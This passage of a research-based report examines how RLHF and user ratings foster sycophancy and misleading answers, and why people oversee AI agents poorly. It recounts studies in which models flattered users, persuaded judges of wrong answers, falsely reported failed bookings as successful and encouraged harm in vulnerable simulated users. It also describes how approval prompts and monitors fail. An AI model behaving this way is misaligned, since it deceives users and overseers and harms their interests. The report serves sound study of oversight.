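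Much of this further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. First, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second model, called the reward model, then learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, usually while limiting how much its behaviour can change.

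A standard formula links the scores to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of the two answers. When the scores are equal, people choose each answer half the time, and when one answer scores a point higher, they choose it about 73% of the time.

The formula has no term for truth, so the score reflects whatever influenced the raters. Suppose a user wrongly believes that antibiotics will cure their cold, and raters choose as if a true answer earned 1 point and agreement with the user earned 1.4 (invented numbers). A false answer that agrees with the user would then score higher than a true one that corrects them.

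| Answer | Points for truth | Points for agreement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Agrees with the user | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The wrong answer leads by 0.4 points, so raters prefer it about 60% of the time. If both answers were equally true, the agreeable one would lead by 1.4 points and win about 80% of the votes. A preference for long answers has the same effect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which a model trained on upvotes from the StackExchange forums produced long answers of lower quality.

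Training can turn raters' slight preference for an answer into a strong tendency for the model to give it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of RLHF in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(β × the difference in reward), where β is how strongly the developer optimises for reward. Suppose the model agreed with the antibiotics user 20% of the time before training, and 60% of raters' choices favoured agreeing. After training, the model would agree about 65% of the time with β at 5 and about 93% with β at 10.

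This habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests is called sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models encourage it. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The correcting replies scored higher on average for most prompts, but the agreeing replies scored higher for roughly 30% to 40%. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others.

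Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but did not test, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may hold the misconception in the prompt. If so, a thumbs-up from an end-user is a riskier training signal than a rating from someone with no stake in the question.

### How much do people reward agreement?

Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so a fair measure of agreeableness must account for whether the user's claim is valid. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) did this for three datasets of human choices, using an AI grader that matched human labels about 92% of the time. The paper's measure was how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

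| Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers asked to choose as if they had written the request (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Users voting on answers to their own prompts (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Annotators from five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But Arena users strongly favoured validation when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter, and their overall preference for agreement was about twice as large on high-stakes claims as on low-stakes ones. This is consistent with Shapira's suspicion about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but doesn't prove it, because the three groups also saw different prompts and answers.

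People who talk to a sycophantic AI tend to like it. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated its responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

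In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions and compared the resulting versions on accuracy and user approval. When a user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. But the 200 people who discussed policy questions with the various versions were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version (3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version with no special instructions) and trusted it less.

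Those participants were discussing matters of opinion, so they weren't knowingly choosing falsehoods, and they may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement. Adding flattery to the ordinary version didn't significantly improve its ratings. But a company choosing between the accurate and ordinary versions by user satisfaction alone would have released the ordinary one, which gave in to users more easily.

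User ratings can miss harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Approval was above average when the AI risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, and also when users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values, often because they had come to regret it. The data can't show how the same users would have rated a franker reply. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that people mark down the harms they have noticed, and someone who has just accepted a falsehood usually hasn't noticed it.

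### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse. This early assessment does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

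Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. The users given the new version seemed to like it. Experienced model designers also tried it. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but its release process didn't include a test for it.

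OpenAI therefore had to choose between the users' approval and a few experts' unease. It sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours.

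Neither group of overseers did well. Users in the trial approved the fault. The experts sensed that something was wrong but only partly identified it, and they had no power to stop the release. Yet within days of the wide release, public use had helped expose the fault.

One likely reason is that an A/B test adds up everyone's reactions. If a more flattering version gets 50 extra thumbs-up and alarms ten people, it looks better. After release, those ten can describe what happened and others can test it, as people did with Twitter's image cropping. Users' reports of a problem were more useful than their votes. But users could only report the fault after the public had been exposed to it, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the case, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

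People who notice sycophancy may still disagree about whether it is a fault. In the online discussions collected in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), one ChatGPT user complained, "I can't trust its evaluation." Another thought that validation from AI had clearly improved someone's mental health.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction. It did not stop using user feedback as a training signal.

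These measures have not eliminated sycophancy from OpenAI's later models. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions, agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three tests where a neutral model would average 50%.

### Can ratings teach a model to mislead its judges?

Sycophancy is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it, but training on ratings may also cause a more serious problem by making wrong answers harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs.

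The study's judges were more capable than typical users. For the reading questions, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance platform Upwork. Each had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, could consult the passage, and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

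| Share of wrong outputs that judges accepted | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call these acceptances false positives, and report increases of 24.1 percentage points on reading and 18.3 on programming. The judges' hit rate in the first row, meaning the share of faults they caught, fell from 59% to about 35%. The models barely improved at the tasks, but they began to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and to write tangled programs that passed the few simple tests the judges tried. The judges put in no less effort, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the programs than before.

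Many people took this as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to deceive. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiments' code and found a serious problem with the reading experiment. During training, the software had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it.

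Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Arena votes, this time using full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had hardly moved in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the study with human judges. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, but Chandna and colleagues did not test how much this mattered. Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real judges often can't check a long text either.

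The original result is now weak evidence that normal RLHF makes models misleading, but it is still good evidence about how reliable the judges were. Competent readers who had three minutes to assess a well-argued wrong answer accepted it about two-thirds of the time.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger, but they distinguish paid annotators from users. They say user feedback has already caused the problem in a real product. The earlier paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. As a booking assistant, the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the software had failed, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage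 harmful behaviour in the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so, while treating everyone else properly.

The researchers had designed these users to be easy to exploit, and the text given to the model hinted at which ones were gullible. The experiment therefore shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than before training, so these tests could not reliably detect them. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

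### Better signals than instant approval

One remedy is to ask people for ratings later, when they know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as learning whether a television had the required resolution. AI models supplied the training ratings. The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 people.

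| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once people knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

Users surveyed immediately would have rated the two assistants as equally good. Delayed feedback works well here because a buyer soon finds out whether the television is the right one. It would be much less useful for a diet whose effects take years to appear, or for a false belief that nothing contradicts. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs might still have been satisfied a month later.

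For questions of fact, developers can give more weight to experts. Suppose users choose the agreeable answer about antibiotics 60% of the time, while doctors choose the correct one 90% of the time. If doctors make more than a fifth of the comparisons, the correct answer gets the higher reward. A fairly small share of expert ratings could therefore make a large difference, if the developer knows which prompts need a doctor.

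Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't by itself remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judging criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.4 points would make the two rewards equal, so training would leave the model agreeing 20% of the time, as it did before. The penalty requires software that can reliably recognise agreement with a false claim, which is difficult when an answer only implies agreement. Training for a high reward may also teach the model to agree in ways that the software misses.

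Separate tests for sycophancy would have helped OpenAI in April 2025, but a single test isn't enough. Naveed and Fain compared two versions of their model, one with milder instructions to flatter and one with stronger instructions. Both validated users about 94% of the time, so measuring validation alone would not have revealed a difference. Under pressure to change its answers, the milder version ended up correct on 44.7% of questions and the stronger one on 8.7%. Tests should also include the personal information that models have in real use. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points when a profile of the user came directly before the question.

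Developers can also use ratings as leads to investigate instead of as scores to maximise. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so those conversations are a good place for an expert to start. The expert would also need to read a random sample of the conversations users liked, because users who have been misled are likely to be satisfied.

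## Can users supervise AI agents that act for them?

People can usually read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an AI agent may buy tickets or delete files before its user checks its work. The user therefore has to catch problems while the agent is working as well as after it finishes.

### What the user has to do

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people ask an agent how much a family of four would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. When setting the task, the user can mention facts that affect the price, such as the children's ages and whether the family lives in Washington State. Many agents then propose a plan that the user can change. As the agent works, it may ask for approval before certain steps, such as a payment, and it records its steps and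 reasons in a trace. At the end, the user checks the result, including the prices and assumptions behind the arithmetic.

A user who misses a mistake at one stage can still catch it later, but it becomes harder to spot. Telling the agent where the family lives takes a few seconds. If the agent assumes the wrong state instead, the user can notice the mistake in the finished answer only if they know that residents pay a different price.

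So far, people most often supervise agents that write software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through the company's service for outside developers in early 2026. Customer service, sales and finance each accounted for no more than a few percent. Coding agents have spread quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) cites research that found signs of them in 16% to 23% of public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in October 2025, and more than twice as often in projects started later.

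Companies also sell agents to the general public for planning trips, making presentations and doing research. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) catalogued 102 products marketed to consumers as agents, though some of them did little on their own. The count doesn't show how many people use these products. Most of the evidence about supervision still comes from programming.

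### When faulty code passes its tests

Programming also suits experiments with planted errors. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short tasks each, such as adding up members' bills, and a coding agent wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code was correct. In another two, it failed the task's automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a written requirement. Participants had to get a pass before handing in their work, but the instructions warned that a pass did not guarantee correct code.

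In the billing task, for example, the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error even if rerunning the supplied example did not, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result. They fixed 27.8% in the first round of three tasks and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. They checked about equally often in both rounds but recognised the defect more often in the second. Participants may have improved partly because they expected a trap, as one said they did after learning that a solution had failed.

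More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the beginners' figure represents two defects out of 12. People who often handed multistep tasks to an AI were not measurably better at finding its mistakes than people who rarely did.

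Participants seldom knew when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

How thoroughly participants thought they had checked was more informative than how confident they were. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. Users may therefore learn more by asking whether they checked as carefully as usual than by asking whether they are sure the result works.

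Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| What happened when the code had a silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The person ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| They checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| They tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
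| They fixed it | 28 |

The most common failure was checking only in a general way, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Few people skipped checking altogether. In 29 of the 43 failures, the person never tested anything specific to the task. Specific tests require an idea of what could go wrong, which is much of what a professional tester brings. Telling users to check more would not by itself give them that idea.

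The difficulty also depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing error, but only one of 12 noticed that another program merged back-to-back classes, treating a class ending at ten and one starting at ten as overlapping. Average confidence was above 4 out of 5 on both tasks. A different set of defects could easily have produced an overall rate well above or below 39%.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed its checks, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. Such brief alertness would be a serious weakness in practice, since agents are right most of the time. However, the second group had only six people, and participants fixed roughly 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the round. A larger study is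 needed to estimate how fast alertness fades.

No professional testers attempted the same tasks, so the experiment can't show how far experts outperform users. The comparison between beginners and advanced programmers suggests that subject knowledge matters a lot but isn't enough, since the advanced programmers still left more than 40% of the silent defects in place.

### Does a better trace help?

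A trace could make up for some of this by showing users where to look. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for an agent that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some knowledge of agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

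In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as they might at work. Ordering a pizza went wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, collecting tuna recipes in 5 of 10, and the aquarium calculation in 10 of 12. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but was "just gonna trust it".

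Participants found the trace long and repetitive, particularly when they returned to it after doing something else. The second study therefore tested three ways of summarising it. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A cited summary linked each claim to a screenshot. A specification listed the requirements for the answer and any assumptions the agent had made. Participants had to judge whether the agent's answer was correct after it had finished its work.

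Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But the participants' explanations also point to a problem with the flowchart. People who approved a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the agent's steps would not reveal an error if the agent opened the right page on the right website but copied the wrong number.

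For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification and linked each requirement to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants used both this display and the plain trace, judging two right and two wrong answers with each. The table's counts of right and wrong answers are calculated from the averages the study reports.

| | Plain trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
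| Wrong answers that people caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers that people rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display didn't help people catch more errors. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people rejected fewer right answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. The effect on accuracy was 0.18. People also took less time when they caught an error (−0.65) and were more confident when they missed one (0.85).

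These estimates are all rough because so few people took part. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the display may not have saved any time. The interval for the effect on users' confidence starts just above zero. If that effect is real, it matters more than the time saved, because a user who is unsure about a wrong answer may still ask someone else.

The green ticks may explain some of the false confidence. The display marked a requirement as met whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if the trace was wrong. A summary of an agent's own record repeats the mistakes in that record and makes them look as if they have already been checked. Participants could open a browser and redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays, but several said they would not do this in everyday life.

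Whether something counted as an error was also sometimes a matter of opinion. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest price or weekends only. Users can decide such questions themselves only if the agent tells them it has made a choice.

### People who are new to agents

The employees in these studies knew what an agent was. Shome and colleagues instead watched 31 people who had never used one, although most used chatbots often. Each person did two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday or making slides for a short talk, with Manus or Operator, an agent that OpenAI has since built into ChatGPT.

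Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not realise that it had failed, so they could not step in. Others blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves.

Some users also misunderstood the agent's requests. When Operator prompted one user to take over and sign in to Google Slides, the user thought they were supposed to make the slides. "You're throwing the job back at me," they complained. Several wanted a button to pause or stop the agent if it went off course. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these users lacked knowledge of the situation and were unsure how to use the power they had.

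Participants caught some errors in the results, and one noticed that Manus had recommended courses that didn't exist. But the researchers did not count how many errors participants missed, and they had deliberately chosen simple tasks. Average usability ratings for each agent and task ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, so people were generally pleased with tools whose failures they often didn't understand. Clearer error messages would deal with a frozen screen but not with an invented course, because the agent presents the course as a success.

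### How experienced developers supervise agents

Professional developers do much of their supervising before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Some had written lists of things the agent must never do, such as delete certain files. Many drew up a plan with the agent, questioned its choices and broke the job into small pieces that they could test one at a time.

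Dividing a task into smaller parts makes the later stages easier to supervise. If an agent writes one function with a known input and output, the developer can check it without reading an entire program. Someone planning a holiday could ask for flights first and check the dates before the agent looks for hotels. The method needs no special training, but users have to know enough about the task to divide it sensibly.

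Few of the developers watched an agent as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect the developers didn't need to, because small tasks finish quickly. Those who did mostly glanced at the trace or reacted to rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Several also found that correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

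Reviewing finished code was harder because the developers hadn't written it, there was a lot of it, and each time they asked for a correction they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. So they took shortcuts. Some assumed the agent had done what its plan said, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Anyone who relied on the tests would have missed the silent defects in Dissanayake's experiment.

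Developers also supervised agents more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. This is a sensible use of limited attention, as long as people judge the stakes correctly. Interviews can show that experienced developers have a strategy, but not how many errors get through.

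### Approving hundreds of steps

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve every risky step, which looks like the most direct form of control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warned that constant requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. At that time, users accepted 93% of the requests. By August 2026 they were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

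A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only 2% of an agent's commands should have been refused, a perfect overseer would approve the other 98%. To measure oversight, a researcher has to know which commands should have been refused.

Anthropic tested whether users would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. It changed only the text on the screen, so nothing harmful could happen. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

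These hit rates are very low for an obvious danger. The decline also fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may already have been the quickest to click. The testers were working in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the files, so people might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also published the figures to support its commercial decision to replace most approval requests with an automatic check. The software developer Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the fatigue is real but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the automatic check's safety.

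People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve a whole plan than when it asks about a single step. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections probably reflected a change of mind or a matter of taste rather than a mistake the user had caught. But a plan describes in ordinary language what the user will get, whereas a request to run a command can be meaningless to someone who doesn't know the command. A lay user is much more likely to notice that a plan includes the wrong hotel than that a line of code will delete a folder.

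Many users had already stopped approving each step. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips approval requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or set the software to stop requesting approval for commands. Since 14 August, the automatic check has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, and in October the company announced that it would extend this to most of its apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

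### Stepping in only when it matters

Users who no longer approve each step can still interrupt. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for newer users.

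Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene at the right moment, and a user who monitors the agent without approving its actions in advance may oversee it better than one who approves every action.

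The data are consistent with that, but they don't show that the interruptions came at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to continue alone. People who have turned off approval requests can stop a step only by interrupting, so they would interrupt more even if they were no more watchful. Those who reach 750 sessions are also unusually committed users, who may have been better at supervising Claude from the start.

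Nobody knows the most important number, which is how many harmful actions the experienced users failed to stop. A driver who brakes more often than others may be more alert or may just drive faster, and counting how often each driver brakes can't show which.

The agent can also stop and ask the user for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent tends to be uncertain in the cases where it makes mistakes. It would not have helped with the aquarium price, because the agent estimated the missing information and continued without asking.

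### Why a successful session is not proof of oversight

Anthropic's June 2026 report on expertise appears more encouraging for ordinary users. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, rated the user's expertise in the task and judged whether the session had succeeded. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the transcript also contained at least one firm sign of success, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request or the user's confirmation.

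Sessions with novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These figures are adjusted for differences in the type, subject and estimated value of the work. Most of the benefit of expertise therefore came from having a working knowledge of the subject.

A person's job mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they told the agent exactly which accounting rules a program had to enforce and noticed when the program broke one.

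The report measures whether people got what they asked for, and a session can succeed because the agent made no mistakes, even if the user supervised it poorly. The report therefore does not establish that an accountant can oversee a coding agent almost as well as a programmer can.

Verified success can also include the failures that matter most for oversight. In Dissanayake's experiment, the checks passed every time a user missed a silent defect, and the user was usually confident. A model reading the transcripts could have counted many of those sessions as verified successes. If non-programmers miss more silent defects than programmers do, this measure could hide the difference. Anthropic did not observe whether the code worked later.

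The link between expertise and success is also partly circular. The AI model rated expertise by how precisely people framed their instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. Someone who checked the work and caught an error would therefore get a higher rating. The finding that experts succeed more often may partly mean that sessions with good checking succeed more often. That would be useful to know, but it doesn't show that knowledge of the subject caused the checking.

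The sessions that ran into trouble are a better measure of oversight, because the user had a problem to respond to. Of these, 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' still reached verified success. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Experts' troubled sessions tended to involve more valuable and probably harder work, so the comparison may understate how much better they recover. But it covers only trouble that was visible in the transcript, such as an error message or a failed test.

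### Are agents pushing people out of the loop?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies build agents wears down the people who are supposed to oversee them. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is safe, keeping track of the plan and foreseeing what might follow. Agents produce information faster than anyone can read it. Most requests for approval are routine, so people approve them out of habit, and automation bias makes them less likely to object when a request is not routine.

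Mitchell and colleagues also worry that people will gradually lose the skills they need to check an agent's work, a risk that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. If companies use careless approvals as training data, the next agent may learn to repeat mistakes that users failed to notice.

The evidence for the short-term argument is fairly strong. The paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, Dissanayake's participants were confident in code that didn't work, and people using Magentic-UI accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. These studies used different agents and different kinds of people, so a flaw in any one study doesn't explain the pattern.

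The long-term argument rests more on evidence from other kinds of automation and on self-reports. One of Dissanayake's interviewees felt their coding skills were "getting rusty", which is a reason to investigate but doesn't measure a decline. None of the agent studies followed the same people for long enough to see whether their ability to find errors declined. That ability might even improve in some respects, because people who use an agent every day see more of its failures. However, experience with agents gave Dissanayake's participants no advantage.

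Selective intervention is a reasonable answer to the overload that Mitchell and colleagues describe. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person who reviewed just those would face eight decisions per thousand actions and would have time to think about each one. They could leave most of the other actions until later because those can be undone.

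However, people can undo a mistake only if they know about it. A billing program that ignores refunds is easy to correct, but it may send wrong bills for months before anyone notices. Selective intervention works much better against sudden, visible dangers than against subtle errors in the finished work, which people still have to find by testing it.

Oversight also depends on who or what selects the steps that users review. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% late in a long one. Suppose one user sees every request in a long session and catches 5% of the dangerous commands, while another sees only a few selected requests, stays alert, and catches 17% of the dangerous commands in that selection. The second user catches more overall only if the selection includes more than about 29% of all the dangerous commands (5 divided by 17). Even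 if it included all of them, the user would still approve 83%. Showing people fewer requests reduces fatigue, but they also need to understand the requests that remain.

Experienced users may well do better than that, because they choose when to step in and care about the outcome. To test this directly, researchers could insert harmless imitations of dangerous actions into the real sessions of consenting users who let their agents run without checking actions in advance, and record how many the users stop in time. Running the same test with new users and professional testers would show whether frequent interruption is a skill people learn from using agents or mainly a sign that they have stopped checking in advance.

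## Does training make users better overseers?

If people can learn to oversee AI by using it a lot, a course might teach them faster. Proposed courses cover how AI works, where it fails, how to check its output, or the subject of the output. Any of these may leave people more knowledgeable and confident without helping them catch more faults. People may also catch more faults only because they object more often, even to correct output.

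Questionnaires are a poor way to find out whether training makes users better overseers. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group (55.2 compared with 51.4), but the two groups rated their ability to recognise persuasion by AI about the same. Knowledge of AI can also come with overconfidence. In a study reported in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. The more useful experiments give people outputs with known faults and record how they respond.

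### Knowing how the system works

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a structural mental model makes people better at catching errors. The researchers chose 48 people who had written cover letters before but knew little about AI writing assistants, and asked each to write one for a customer service job in 15 to 20 minutes. When a participant pressed Tab, an AI assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had altered the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammatical error, such as a verb that didn't agree with its subject.

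Before writing, half of the participants watched a video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a longer video that also explained how it worked: a language model produced a batch of likely continuations, the software filtered them, and both the existing text and the user's instructions influenced the result. This second group did better on questions about these mechanisms, so they had learned what the video taught.

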